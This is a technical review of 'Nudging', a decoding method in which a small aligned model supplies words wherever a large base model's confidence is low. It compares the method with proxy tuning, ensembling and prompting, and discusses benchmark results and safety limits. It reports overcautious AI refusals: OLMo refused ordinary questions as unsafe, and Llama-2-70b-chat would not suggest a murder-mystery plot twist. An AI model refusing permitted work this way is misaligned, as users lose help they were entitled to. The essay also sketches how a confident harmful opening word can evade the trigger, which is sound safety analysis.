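Fei and colleagues repeated the measurement with Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b, OLMo-7b and their aligned versions, and also measured the base model's confidence. They used 200 prompts from each of three sources: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions) and just-eval-instruct (Lin and colleagues' collection of open-ended and safety prompts). They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's top token was not among the base model's top three. Lin and colleagues call these positions "shifted".

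The two models disagreed more often when the base model was less confident. On GSM8K, when Llama-2-70b's highest token probability was below 0.1, its top token differed from the aligned model's more than 90% of the time. Flagging positions where this probability was below 0.5 caught over 80% of alignment-related positions while flagging only 11% of all positions. Flagging 11% of positions at random would catch about 11% of the alignment-related ones.

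It also produces many false alarms. If 5% to 7% of all positions are alignment-related, as in Lin and colleagues' model pairs, and the threshold catches 80% of those, then only about 36% to 51% of the flagged positions are alignment-related. At the rest, the aligned model's word was already among the base model's top three, like "is" in the Aldrin example. Misses are rarer, at most 1.4% of all tokens on the same assumptions, or about four in a 300-token reply, but one of those could be the word that begins a refusal.

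A trigger also needs a guide model that can supply suitable tokens. To test whether a small aligned model could stand in for a large one, Fei and colleagues compared the two only at alignment-related positions. The table shows how often the large aligned model's top token was among the small one's top three.

| Large and small aligned models | GSM8K | MMLU | just-eval-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
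| Llama-2, 70b and 7b | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2, 27b and 2b | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo, 7b and 1b | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that aligned models of different sizes typically agree at these positions. The OLMo figures fit that conclusion poorly, and the test is lenient. A guide that decodes greedily writes only its first choice, so it would write the large model's word at fewer positions than the table suggests, unless its first choice was always the one that matched. However, a different word is not always a failure, since many openings, such as "Sure" and "Great", are interchangeable.

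### How far the correlation goes

Part of the link between low confidence and disagreement is arithmetic. Suppose a base model's most likely token has a probability of 0.06 and its fourth has 0.04. Moving slightly more than 0.01 from the first to the fourth reverses their order. If the top token has a probability of 0.90, the fourth can have at most 0.033, and training would have to move more than 0.43 to reverse them. Almost any further training, even if unrelated to alignment, would therefore cause more disagreement where the base model is unsure. A comparison with a base model trained further on ordinary text would show how much of the pattern comes from alignment. The rule can still be useful whatever the cause, but some of the disagreements it finds will be trivial.

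A larger gap lies between the text in the measurement and the text in actual use, because Lin's and Fei's teams both fed the base model an aligned model's words. After "Thank you for asking! The", a base model is already in the middle of a helpful reply, and Lin and colleagues found that it could continue fluently from there. When a base model does most of the writing, it may take a direction the aligned model never would. The measurement doesn't show whether the base model's confidence would drop in that case.

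*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides some evidence that a few words can shift a base model towards aligned behaviour. The researchers measure a branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a value of 12 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, aligned models had branching factors two to five times lower than base models, and at the start of a reply the gap could be as large as 12 to 1.2. When the researchers gave a base model a short opening in the aligned style, its branching factor also fell quickly. They suggest that alignment steers a model towards opening words that lead to predictable continuations already present in the base model.

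Yang and colleagues offer another explanation for why the two models converge later in a reply. Branching factors usually fall as a text gets longer, in both base and aligned models. A controlled experiment that varied the preceding text indicated that this fall was largely independent of the task and of alignment, although unexpected context could raise the branching factor again. The convergence that Lin and colleagues observed may therefore arise partly because any text becomes more predictable as it continues.

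### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model, LIMA, on only 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If this is right, a guide only needs to supply the format.

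Lin and colleagues tested the idea without training the model, using a fixed prompt that contained general instructions and three example answers. In one example, the answer to a question about torturing a friend who stole money explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. On a scale from 1 to 5, ChatGPT scored the safety of replies to 200 harmful or adversarial prompts, and GPT-4 scored replies to 800 ordinary ones. The prompt raised Llama-2-7b's safety score from 1.57 to 4.29 and its helpfulness score from 3.05 to 4.22, compared with 5.00 and 4.10 for the aligned version. With eight examples, safety rose to 4.97 but helpfulness fell to 4.08. The same prompt later made OLMo refuse ordinary questions in Fei and colleagues' tests, so its success depends on the model. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training.

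Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that such evaluations reward style. They trained one copy of Llama-3-8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24%. Lin and colleagues scored factual accuracy separately from style, which partly answers this objection.

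Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of training examples. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D, P ∝ D^(1/b), for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and multi-step questions. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Another critique, *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), counts knowledge as superficial if retraining only a model's output layer can recover it. Such knowledge accounted for much of alignment, but did not include reasoning or the use of context.

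The best case for the hypothesis comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, who restate it in terms of information. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ },

where P is a program that adapts the model to the task. A prompt, a small training set and a set of changed parameters can all be part of such a program, so their sizes are comparable in bits. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

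The shortest programs found were often tiny. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, where none of the three base models tested exceeded 29.6% without help. The best performance on an instruction-following test took a program of a little over a megabyte. These sizes are upper bounds, because the true minimum cannot be computed. They also exclude the standard software libraries the programs use.

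Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra's team by making the target score part of the definition, since the last few points on a task may require a great deal of information. They object that the output-layer study's method yields programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that superficial knowledge need not sit in one layer. But they decline to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for adaptation to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis a matter of degree and hard to refute. Their results also show that post-training greatly shortens the program a model needs to approach its best score. The base version of SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes, while the post-trained models gained little from programs longer than about a kilobyte. Some of that difference may arise because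 their post-training data included the training sets for these tests.

All sides accept that a model can learn the form of a good answer from very little data. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) supports a similar view with experiments on a one-billion-parameter OLMo model, in which a little instruction tuning taught the form and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The sides disagree about whether better reasoning is a new ability or easier access to one the model already had. Either way, a small guide can supply the form with little compute but may lack the reasoning. A guide's success also doesn't confirm the short-program version of the hypothesis, because a 7-billion-parameter guide takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

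### What reinforcement learning changes

Newer models are often trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. Lin and colleagues did not examine this kind of training. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied its effects on Qwen2.5-32B, using mathematics problems, by measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the base and trained models' distributions. This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and at most 0.69. It was near zero at more than 98% of positions after a cautious training method, SimpleRL, and at more than 83% after a less constrained one, DAPO.

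They then let the base model write and took a token from the trained model wherever the divergence passed a threshold. As in the alignment methods, the base model defers to the trained model at the level of single tokens. The table shows the results on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition. The share replaced includes only tokens where the trained model's choice differed from the base model's.

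| Training method and test | Base model | Trained model | Share of tokens replaced | Base model with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 25.5% | 3.9% | Above 25% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 5.3% | 12.7% | 1.5% | Above 14% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2% | 44.8% | 7.8% | Above 44% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0% | 32.0% | 6.5% | Above 33% |

In the reverse experiment, putting base-model tokens at about 5% of positions in the SimpleRL model's text lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 to the base model's level. Many of the swapped words looked interchangeable to a human reader, so a word choice that seems stylistic can change the answer a model reaches.

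Changing a few well-chosen tokens can therefore give most of the benefit of training. But Meng and colleagues found those tokens by comparing the base model's distributions with those of a trained copy of the same large model. Selecting tokens by the base model's confidence would have found only some of them. SimpleRL mostly changed tokens where the base model was uncertain, but DAPO also changed predictions the base model had made confidently.

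At the positions with high divergence, the trained model's top token was already in the base model's top three more than 80% of the time after DAPO and more than 90% after SimpleRL. Fei and colleagues' rank-based definition would not count any of these tokens as alignment-related, although the replacements mattered a great deal to the answers.

These proportions depend on the training. Instruction tuning changed far more positions than DAPO in the same base model, and concentrated its changes more where the base model was uncertain. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning method that departs further from the base model. On 30 hard mathematics problems, the method made tokens with a base probability below 0.001 the most likely choice more than ten times as often as the comparison methods did. The base model can be highly confident in a different token at such positions.

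### Calibration before and after post-training

Fei and colleagues explain their result partly by the calibration of base models, and recent work broadly supports that premise. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when they improve accuracy. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) asked Llama 2 the same questions in different words, before and after RLHF. Combining the answers to several wordings hardly improved the base model's calibration, which suggests that the model was already well calibrated on each wording. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording.

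The conversation format seems to be one cause of overconfidence in instruction-tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that these models place too much confidence in an answer when they assess it as their own. *BaseCal* (2026) uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

There are exceptions in both directions. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), several models were often confident in wrong answers to mathematics problems even before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was already above 0.3, and the training made them more overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) shows that post-training can also restore calibration. Further supervised training reduced the error to 0.034 in Qwen3-4B-Instruct,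 whose earlier training had ended with reinforcement learning.

All of these studies test calibration on a model's answers, which is only indirect evidence about the words an aligned model would change, but their results do bear on which model's confidence to use. Using only the base model's probabilities avoids most of the damage post-training does to calibration. If the rule instead hands over whenever the guide is more confident than the base model, it would tend to hand over too often, especially in the first few words of a reply, where Yang and colleagues found the widest gap between the two models.

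## Letting a small aligned model write the uncertain tokens

Nudging, which Fei and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, uses a small aligned model (the guide) to write one word whenever the large base model's highest next-token probability falls below a threshold, γ. Most of the evidence concerns instruction-following, tested on benchmarks such as school mathematics and general knowledge, and less of it concerns safety.

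### How the two models write a reply

The base model proposes tokens one after another, and the program keeps them as long as the base model's top probability is at least γ. At the first position where that probability is below γ, the program has the guide continue the text and keeps only the guide's first word. The base model then continues from the text with that word added.

On the apple problem, Llama-2-70b alone added 1 + 1 + 1 and got three. With Llama-2-7b-chat as its guide, the reply began "Great, let's solve this problem step by step", listed 1, 2 and 3 slices for the three people in a numbered list, and correctly totalled six. The table shows how the rule could produce this reply with γ = 0.4. The probabilities and the exact split of tokens between the two models are invented, but Fei and colleagues give "Great" and "1." as typical of the words that guides insert.

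| Point in the reply | Base model's top probability | Writer | Text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.15 | Guide | Great, |
| After "Great," | 0.55 or higher | Base model | let's solve this problem step by step. |
| After the first sentence | 0.30 | Guide | 1. |
| After "1." | 0.60 or higher | Base model | The three people's slices: 1, 2 and 3 |
| After the third person | 0.35 | Guide | 4. |
| After "4." | 0.70 or higher | Base model | The sum, 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, and a closing sentence |
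| After the closing sentence | 0.20 | Guide | A marker that ends the reply |

In this trace the base model does all the arithmetic. The guide supplies only the layout of a worked solution. After "step by step" and "1.", a first step is a more likely continuation than a bare answer.

The guide can also redirect a reply that has gone off course. In another example, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 are called back, so 17 are not. Llama-2-70b alone answered 21. The guide, this time Llama-2-13b-chat, opened with "Sure, I'd", and the base model continued with an offer to help but then wrote that it was not sure it understood. The guide's next words, "So, let's", led into a step-by-step solution and the right answer.

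### Whole words, endings and caching

The program takes a whole word from the guide, up to the next space, because the base model may turn a single token into the wrong word. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, the Llama-2 guide mostly began with "Sure". When the program inserted that token alone, the base model tended to complete it as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer. Taking "Sure," with its comma prevents this. Using whole words also allows the method to combine models that split text into tokens differently, since the models exchange ordinary text. The exact test in speculative decoding, by contrast, needs a shared vocabulary.

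A base model often keeps writing after it has answered, so the program relies on the guide to end the reply. Many things could follow a finished answer, so the base model's confidence is likely to drop there and trigger a call to the guide. On each call, the guide writes up to 16 tokens. If its reply ends within those tokens, the program adds the whole passage and stops. Otherwise, the program keeps only the first word. The guide can therefore also write an entire short refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", if the base model has low confidence in the first word.

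Three further rules prevent endless replies. The program stops at 512 tokens, or if the guide supplies the same word three rounds in a row. If the base model repeats a passage of more than 16 tokens from earlier in the reply, the program discards the repetition and calls the guide.

Switching between models would be slow if each one had to reprocess the whole text at every turn. Prefix caching avoids this by storing a model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, so each model needs to process only the words the other has added since its last turn.

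### Chow's rule with the roles reversed

Narasimhan and colleagues write the token-level form of Chow's rule as

defer when maxᵥ q(v | text so far) < 1 − α,

where q is the default model's distribution. Nudging calls the guide when

maxᵥ P_base(v | question and reply so far) < γ.

If q = P_base and γ = 1 − α, these rules are the same, except that q now comes from the large model and the small model supplies the word.

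Nudging therefore shares a weakness that Chow's rule has when the second model is a specialist. It uses the guide for an obscure date just as it does for an opening phrase if the base model's confidence is the same.

A low threshold gives some protection, because the top probability can be below 0.4 only if at least three tokens share the total, and below 0.3 only if at least four do. A base model that is evenly divided between two dates has a top probability near 0.5, so it still writes the token itself. At the start of a reply, where there are dozens of possible openings, the top probability can easily fall below the threshold. The protection fails when the base model is choosing among many names or numbers.

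The trigger can also be used without an aligned model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* describes a method that detects high token entropy and then generates the tokens to insert using gradients from a reward model, which is trained to score replies.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 13 datasets. Eleven are standard benchmarks of mathematics, common sense, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge, and the other two are the ordinary and safety prompts of just-eval-instruct. They sampled 1,000 test examples per dataset to limit costs. All models used greedy decoding, and the prompts for the 11 benchmarks asked for reasoning steps but contained no worked examples. The table gives average accuracy on the 11 benchmarks.

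| Family | Base model | Guide | Large aligned model | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70b base, 7b guide) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 56.7% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2 (27b base, 2b guide) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| OLMo (7b base, 1b guide) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 39.2% | 40.8% |

With Gemma-2, Nudging closed 93% of the gap between the base model and the large aligned model, while the small aligned model, the guide, wrote only about 5% of the tokens. The guide alone would have closed 70% of that gap, so it is a harder baseline to beat than the base model. Nudging still beat the guide by 9.5 to 15.4 points on average. Across the three model families and 11 benchmarks, it beat both the base model and the guide in 24 of 33 cases.

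Nudging's leads over the large aligned Llama-2 and OLMo models are much less secure, because they come from a few benchmarks. Each pair of figures in the next table lists the large aligned model's accuracy first and Nudging's second.

| Benchmark | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 48.5 / 46.2 | 85.4 / 74.6 | 14.1 / 24.2 |
| MultiArith (simple arithmetic problems) | 63.9 / 71.1 | 99.4 / 92.2 | 32.8 / 71.1 |
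| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 / 57.4 | 75.1 / 66.8 | 49.8 / 41.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.3 / 59.2 | 71.7 / 69.8 | 70.9 / 68.5 |
| Coin Flip | 38.3 / 57.4 | 11.3 / 42.7 | 44.9 / 47.1 |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 31.3 / 38.7 | 82.0 / 86.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

In the coin-flip puzzles, several people each flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must say which way up it ends. The large aligned Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models tended to answer that the chance was 50%, which Nudging mostly avoided. Without the coin-flip and last-letter puzzles, the Llama-2 averages are 61.6% for the large aligned model and 60.0% for Nudging. With OLMo, Nudging leads only because of MultiArith. Without that benchmark, the large aligned model averages 39.8% and Nudging 37.8%.

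The last-letter puzzles, which require joining the last letters of several words, are the clearest case of two models together solving problems that each rarely solves alone. Gemma-2-27b solved 6.7% and its guide 4.7%, but the combination solved 86%. Scores on this benchmark are sensitive to format, though. In a separate test with Llama-3, the 70-billion-parameter aligned model scored 2.7% because it wrote the letters in capitals, and 94% when the researchers ignored case.

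### Weak baselines, lenient grading and tuned thresholds

The base models' scores are a poor measure of what they know. Asked which of four people was an entrepreneur, Gemma-2-27b added Richard Branson as option E and kept listing business figures until it ran out of space. Given a simple subtraction problem, it wrote "Step 1: Step 2:" and continued past step 80 without solving the problem. A fixed prompt with three example answers raised Llama-2-70b from 10.0% to 47.3% on GSM8K without any guide model. Much of Nudging's gain over the base models therefore comes from getting them to attempt the question and then stop.

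Only the final answer is graded. For mathematics, a program takes the last number in the reply. For the other standard benchmarks, GPT-4o is told to ignore the reasoning and compare the final answer with the correct one. Fei and colleagues checked by hand that GPT-4o's grading was generally accurate. But a reply with faulty reasoning can still get full marks, as one of their MultiArith examples shows. Emily has 41 seeds, plants 29 in a big garden and puts four in each small one, so she has (41 − 29) / 4 = 3 small gardens. The nudged OLMo model wrongly equated 29/41 with 7/8, calculated that there were 24 seeds in the big garden, divided by seven and answered three. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it comes from the benchmark on which OLMo's lead depends.

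The choice of thresholds may also favour Nudging slightly, because the reported averages use the values that gave the best results, γ = 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other families. The effect is probably small, since results on three of the benchmarks changed little for any γ between 0.2 and 0.5. It could still account for much of the average leads over the large aligned Llama-2 and OLMo models, which are only 1.2 and 1.6 points, but the gains over the guides are too large for it to explain much of them.

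### Which guide, and which base model

Because the models exchange words, the guide can come from a different model family than the base model. The table shows the results of steering Gemma-2-27b with three guides. By itself, Gemma-2-27b scored 6.7% on GSM8K and 17.7% on MMLU.

| Guide | Guide alone: GSM8K | Guide alone: MMLU | With Gemma-2-27b: GSM8K | With Gemma-2-27b: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
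| OLMo-7b-it | 14.1% | 49.8% | 43.3% | 64.4% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 25.5% | 40.9% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.8% | 57.5% | 74.6% | 66.8% |

With the Llama-2 guide, Gemma-2-27b beat Llama-2-70b-chat, which scored 48.5% and 57.4%. A developer could therefore reuse an old guide with a newer, stronger base model, which would be useful if the guide's custom training had been expensive.

The choice of guide matters far more on GSM8K, where the results span 31 points, than on MMLU, where they span fewer than three. The guides rank in the same order on GSM8K alone as they do when combined with the base model. An MMLU answer depends mainly on a fact that the base model may know, whereas a badly chosen word can start a wrong step at many points in a mathematics solution. OLMo-7b-it and Llama-2-7b-chat are more than three times the size of Gemma-2-2b-it, so a guide's size does not reliably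 indicate its value.

Within the Gemma-2 family, Fei and colleagues varied the sizes of the base model and the guide separately on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Larger guides improved little on the smallest one, while larger base models gave substantial gains. The researchers take this as further evidence that alignment adds little ability. But a larger guide also has few chances to use any extra knowledge, because the rule has it write only one token in twenty, mostly words such as "Here" and "1."

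### What the method costs to run

The guide usually writes about 10% of the final tokens. On the just-eval-instruct prompts, it wrote 15.7% for Llama-2, 5.5% for Gemma-2 and 17.9% for OLMo. With prefix caching, Llama-2-70b and its 7-billion-parameter guide ran at 0.87 times the speed of Llama-2-70b alone.

A rough calculation explains the size of this overhead. The guide writes up to 16 tokens at each call. If it is called for every tenth token of the reply, and each of its tokens takes a tenth as much compute as one from the base model, it adds 0.1 × 16 × 0.1 = 0.16 of the base model's compute. Most of this overhead would then come from looking ahead to check whether the reply should end, rather than from writing the words the guide contributes. Keeping both models in memory also takes about 10% more memory than keeping the large one alone.

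The method is more wasteful when the models run behind a commercial interface. There the program requests 16 tokens at a time from the base model and discards everything from the first uncertain one onwards. If the guide writes a share R of the final tokens and each request is for L tokens, the share of base-model tokens that the program discards is at most

L / (1/R + L − 1).

For Llama-2 on just-eval-instruct, with R = 0.157 and L = 16, this bound is 74.9%. The measured figure was 73.3%, so the base model generated nearly four tokens for each one the program kept. With Gemma-2, whose guide acted less often, the program discarded 47.5% of the base model's tokens.

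### Comparison with ensembling and proxy tuning

Two other methods combine the models' distributions at every token. The average ensemble averages the base model's and the guide's probabilities, using the five most likely tokens from each. Proxy tuning takes the change that alignment made to a small model's scores and adds it to the large base model's scores, so it needs both the base and aligned versions of the small model. Fei and colleagues compared the methods on 200 examples from each standard benchmark.

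| Method | Llama-2 | Gemma-2 | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ensemble | 48.0% | 65.9% | 36.9% |
| Proxy tuning | 53.2% | 61.2% | 36.3% |
| Nudging | 58.0% | 70.9% | 42.0% |

Nudging had the best average score in every model family, but it was not the best method on every task. With Gemma-2, proxy tuning did better on all three mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, where it scored 78.5% and nudging scored 76.5%. Nudging's lead in the Gemma-2 average came largely from the last-letter puzzles, where it scored 86.0%, compared with 49.3% for the ensemble and 25.3% for proxy tuning. Without those puzzles, its lead over the ensemble shrinks from 5 points to about 2.

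The researchers had to write their own version of proxy tuning, which used only the 100 most likely tokens from each model. It scored 42.5% on GSM8K. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) reported 32.0% for the original version with the same Llama-2 models, compared with 9.6% for the base model and 51.8% for the large chat model. The prompts and samples differed, but nothing in these figures suggests that the reimplementation put proxy tuning at a disadvantage.

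Nudging also finished 100 GSM8K problems in 286 seconds, while the ensemble took 3,026 and proxy tuning 5,330. This advantage applies to models called through an interface without prefix caching. The ensemble and proxy tuning called the base model separately for every token and reprocessed the whole text each time, whereas one call in Nudging could yield up to 16 tokens. With caching, all three methods would still need the base model at every token, and the difference should be much smaller.

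The comparison covers only the standard benchmarks. On safety, Liu and colleagues had found that proxy tuning reduced Llama-2-70b's rate of toxic continuations from 67.4% to zero on ToxiGen, a set of hateful statements that a model should not continue. That test measures one narrow form of harm, and Nudging has no score on it.

### Comparison with a fixed prompt

Prompting is the simplest alternative, because it needs no second model at all. Fei and colleagues used the three-example prompt from Lin's team, which is 1,011 tokens long. On the 11 standard benchmarks it gave averages of 46.6% for Llama-2, 59.8% for Gemma-2 and 16.2% for OLMo, well below Nudging's 57.9%, 70.3% and 40.8%. (The main text puts the Llama-2 average at 47.6%, but the individual scores average 46.6%.)

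The prompt did badly on tasks unlike its examples. On the coin-flip puzzles, Llama-2 and Gemma-2 both scored 9.2% with the prompt, compared with 57.4% and 42.7%, respectively, under Nudging. OLMo's average was low partly because the prompt led it to refuse ordinary questions as unsafe.

On knowledge questions, however, the prompt was better for the two stronger families. Llama-2 scored 63.9% on MMLU with the prompt and 57.4% with Nudging, and Gemma-2 scored 70.4% and 66.8%. Both families also scored higher on ARC-Challenge with the prompt. With a prompt, the large model writes every word itself, so one would expect these results if the small model sometimes replaces a better word. The example answers in the prompt may also have helped directly, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of those replacements.

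The prompt was also slightly better than Nudging on everyday open-ended instructions with Llama-2 and Gemma-2. Lin's team designed the prompt for such requests, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot than coin-flip puzzles are. A developer with a strong base model might reasonably try a prompt first for these requests. The prompt takes up part of the model's context window, but the operator can process it once and cache the result for every question.

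### The safety prompts

Fei and colleagues tested safety on the 200 harmful or adversarial prompts in just-eval-instruct, with GPT-4o scoring each reply from 1 to 5. For the whole benchmark, they kept the threshold at 0.4 for Llama-2 but raised it from 0.3 to 0.4 for Gemma-2 and to 0.5 for OLMo, which let the small aligned models in those two families intervene more often. They report that Nudging was safer than the base models and performed about as well as the aligned ones.

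The result is promising, but an average score is a weak test of safety. If 195 replies score 5 and five give full instructions for something dangerous and score 1, the average is still 4.9. The score also does not penalise needless refusals. Lin and colleagues observed that Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery. A guide from the same family might cause similar refusals, which only the separate scores for ordinary requests could reveal.

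Prompting had already achieved nearly perfect safety scores on the same 200 prompts. Using ChatGPT rather than GPT-4o as the judge, Lin and colleagues reported scores for Llama-2-70b of 1.50 without help, 4.96 with the three-example prompt and 5.00 for the chat version. A shorter prompt, whose only example answer was about renewable energy, reached 4.88, though its general instructions stressed social responsibility and the option to refuse. If a few sentences of instruction can do this, a high score for Nudging shows that the base model is easy to steer on these prompts, but is weaker evidence of whether confidence is a dependable trigger.

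All the tests were in English, and a guide may be weaker in languages that made up little of its alignment training. Fei and colleagues also warn that people could use the method to make a base model less safe.

### Complex instructions and stronger guides

One prompt in just-eval-instruct asks for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. The base model Llama-2-70b produced a long string of words such as "young", "yummy" and "yodeling", which mostly followed the rule but soon became repetitive. With its guide, it wrote a polite introduction followed by "You are a helpful assistant." Gemma-2 gave the same sentence without an introduction. The words came from the start of the prompt, which described the model as a helpful assistant. OLMo's base model had low confidence at every token, so the guide wrote the entire reply, which also broke the rule.

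Fei and colleagues conclude that the words a guide inserts can spoil a base model's partly successful attempt, and that a small guide may not be enough for complex tasks. They leave open how the method handles instructions with several sub-tasks or questions about long documents. The look-ahead checks only whether the guide would end the reply. No step checks whether the guide's word fits a constraint the base model was already following.

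Their test with Llama-3 raises a more general problem. An 8-billion-parameter guide steered the 70-billion-parameter base model, with these results on seven of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | 70b base | 8b guide | 70b aligned | Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.7% | 73.3% | 82.8% | 68.5% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 51.0% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 70.3% |
| MultiArith | 57.8% | 78.9% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
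| MMLU | 57.9% | 64.9% | 78.4% | 66.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.8% | 72.7% | 81.3% | 72.0% |
| Date Understanding | 38.5% | 56.9% | 74.0% | 56.1% |
| Last Letter Concatenation | 34.0% | 21.3% | 2.7% | 42.0% |

Nudging improved on the base model in all seven rows but did worse than the guide alone in five, probably because Llama-3's developers used post-training to strengthen mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as to teach the form of a good reply. On MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems, the small aligned model scored 51.9% without examples, while the large base model scored 41.4% with them. When the guide is better at mathematics, returning control to the base model after one word lowers the quality of the solution. An operator with these two models would get better mathematics from the guide alone, at much lower cost.

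## When the guide is wrong, or is never asked

A method that calls a small aligned model, the guide, whenever a large base model is unsure can fail in two ways. The base model may be confident in a word that an aligned model would avoid, so the program never calls the guide. The program may also call the guide and get a worse word than the base model would have written. Calling the guide more often makes the first failure rarer but creates more chances for the second. The studies in this section measure both instruction-following and safety, but some of their safety results come from large models that developers had already aligned.

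### A confident mistake

Suppose a user makes a harmful request and only two words are plausible at the start of the reply. The probabilities are invented.

| First word of the reply | Base model | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Begins a harmful answer | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Begins a refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.4, or any other up to 0.90, Nudging keeps the base model's word without running the guide. A threshold above 0.90 would call the guide for a large share of the reply, including many facts that the base model is more likely to get right. A trigger based on entropy would probably miss this word too, since the distribution's entropy is only 0.47 bits.

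Comparing the two models' confidence doesn't solve the problem either. Diff and OPT, two of the rules that Narasimhan and colleagues built for speculative cascades, would both keep the harmful word at α = 0.3, because the guide's top probability is only 0.05 higher than the base model's. The researchers' token-specific rule uses the guide's probability for the word itself. If the base model drafts and the guide checks, that probability must be at least 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665. The guide gives the harmful word a probability of 0.05, so the rule rejects it.

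This rule needs the guide's probabilities at every position, which a small guide can supply with little compute. The main risk is to accuracy, because the rule cannot distinguish a difference in behaviour from a difference in knowledge. Suppose the base model correctly gives "1969" a probability of 0.95, while the guide gives "1968" 0.60 and "1969" 0.10. The cut-off is then 0.42, and the rule rejects the right date.

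There is only indirect evidence of how often a base model is confident in an unwanted word. Fei and colleagues measured a threshold of 0.5, which missed a little under a fifth of alignment-related positions, and the lower thresholds they mostly used for Nudging must miss at least as many. Their figures don't show how many of the missed words decided whether a reply was safe.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging pattern in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*. Harmful prompts made their models more uncertain than ordinary prompts did, so an entropy trigger acted on a larger share of the tokens in those replies. But a model could still be confident at the token where it begins to comply, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects on what follows.

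### More guidance, worse answers

In *To Intervene or Not* (June 2026), Gan, Li and Luo tested Nudging on nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Small aligned models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters guided base models of 8 to 9 billion, from the same family and from different ones. The six benchmarks covered mathematics, exam questions, school science, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and two sets of safety-related prompts.

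The choice of guide made a large difference. On a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, Llama-3.1-8B solved 11% without a guide, 59% with a Gemma guide and 27% with a Qwen guide. A guide from the same model family is not necessarily a good match. When a Qwen model guided another Qwen model, the combination failed on every benchmark.

Pairs in which the guide wrote more of the text also tended to score worse. The correlation was statistically significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and XSTest, one of the safety-related sets. The poor results generally came from pairs in which the guide supplied more than 20% of the tokens. The researchers call this the intervention paradox, and suggest that a guide may struggle at the same positions as the base model. If the guide writes "+" where a solution needs "−", the base model has to continue from a faulty equation. Its confidence drops, the program calls the guide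 again, and the errors accumulate.

The correlation is weak evidence for this explanation. Each benchmark has only nine pairs, and each guide appears in three of them, so one poor guide can produce much of the pattern. The pairs with a Qwen guide had intervention rates of 22% to 34% in the main tests, and several of them also scored badly. When a task is hard for the base model, the model may call the guide more often and also give more wrong answers, even if the guide does no harm.

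To check whether too much guidance was the cause, the researchers rejected all further guidance once it exceeded 15% of the tokens. Accuracy on GSM8K fell for all four pairs they tested, which suggests that too much guidance was not the cause.

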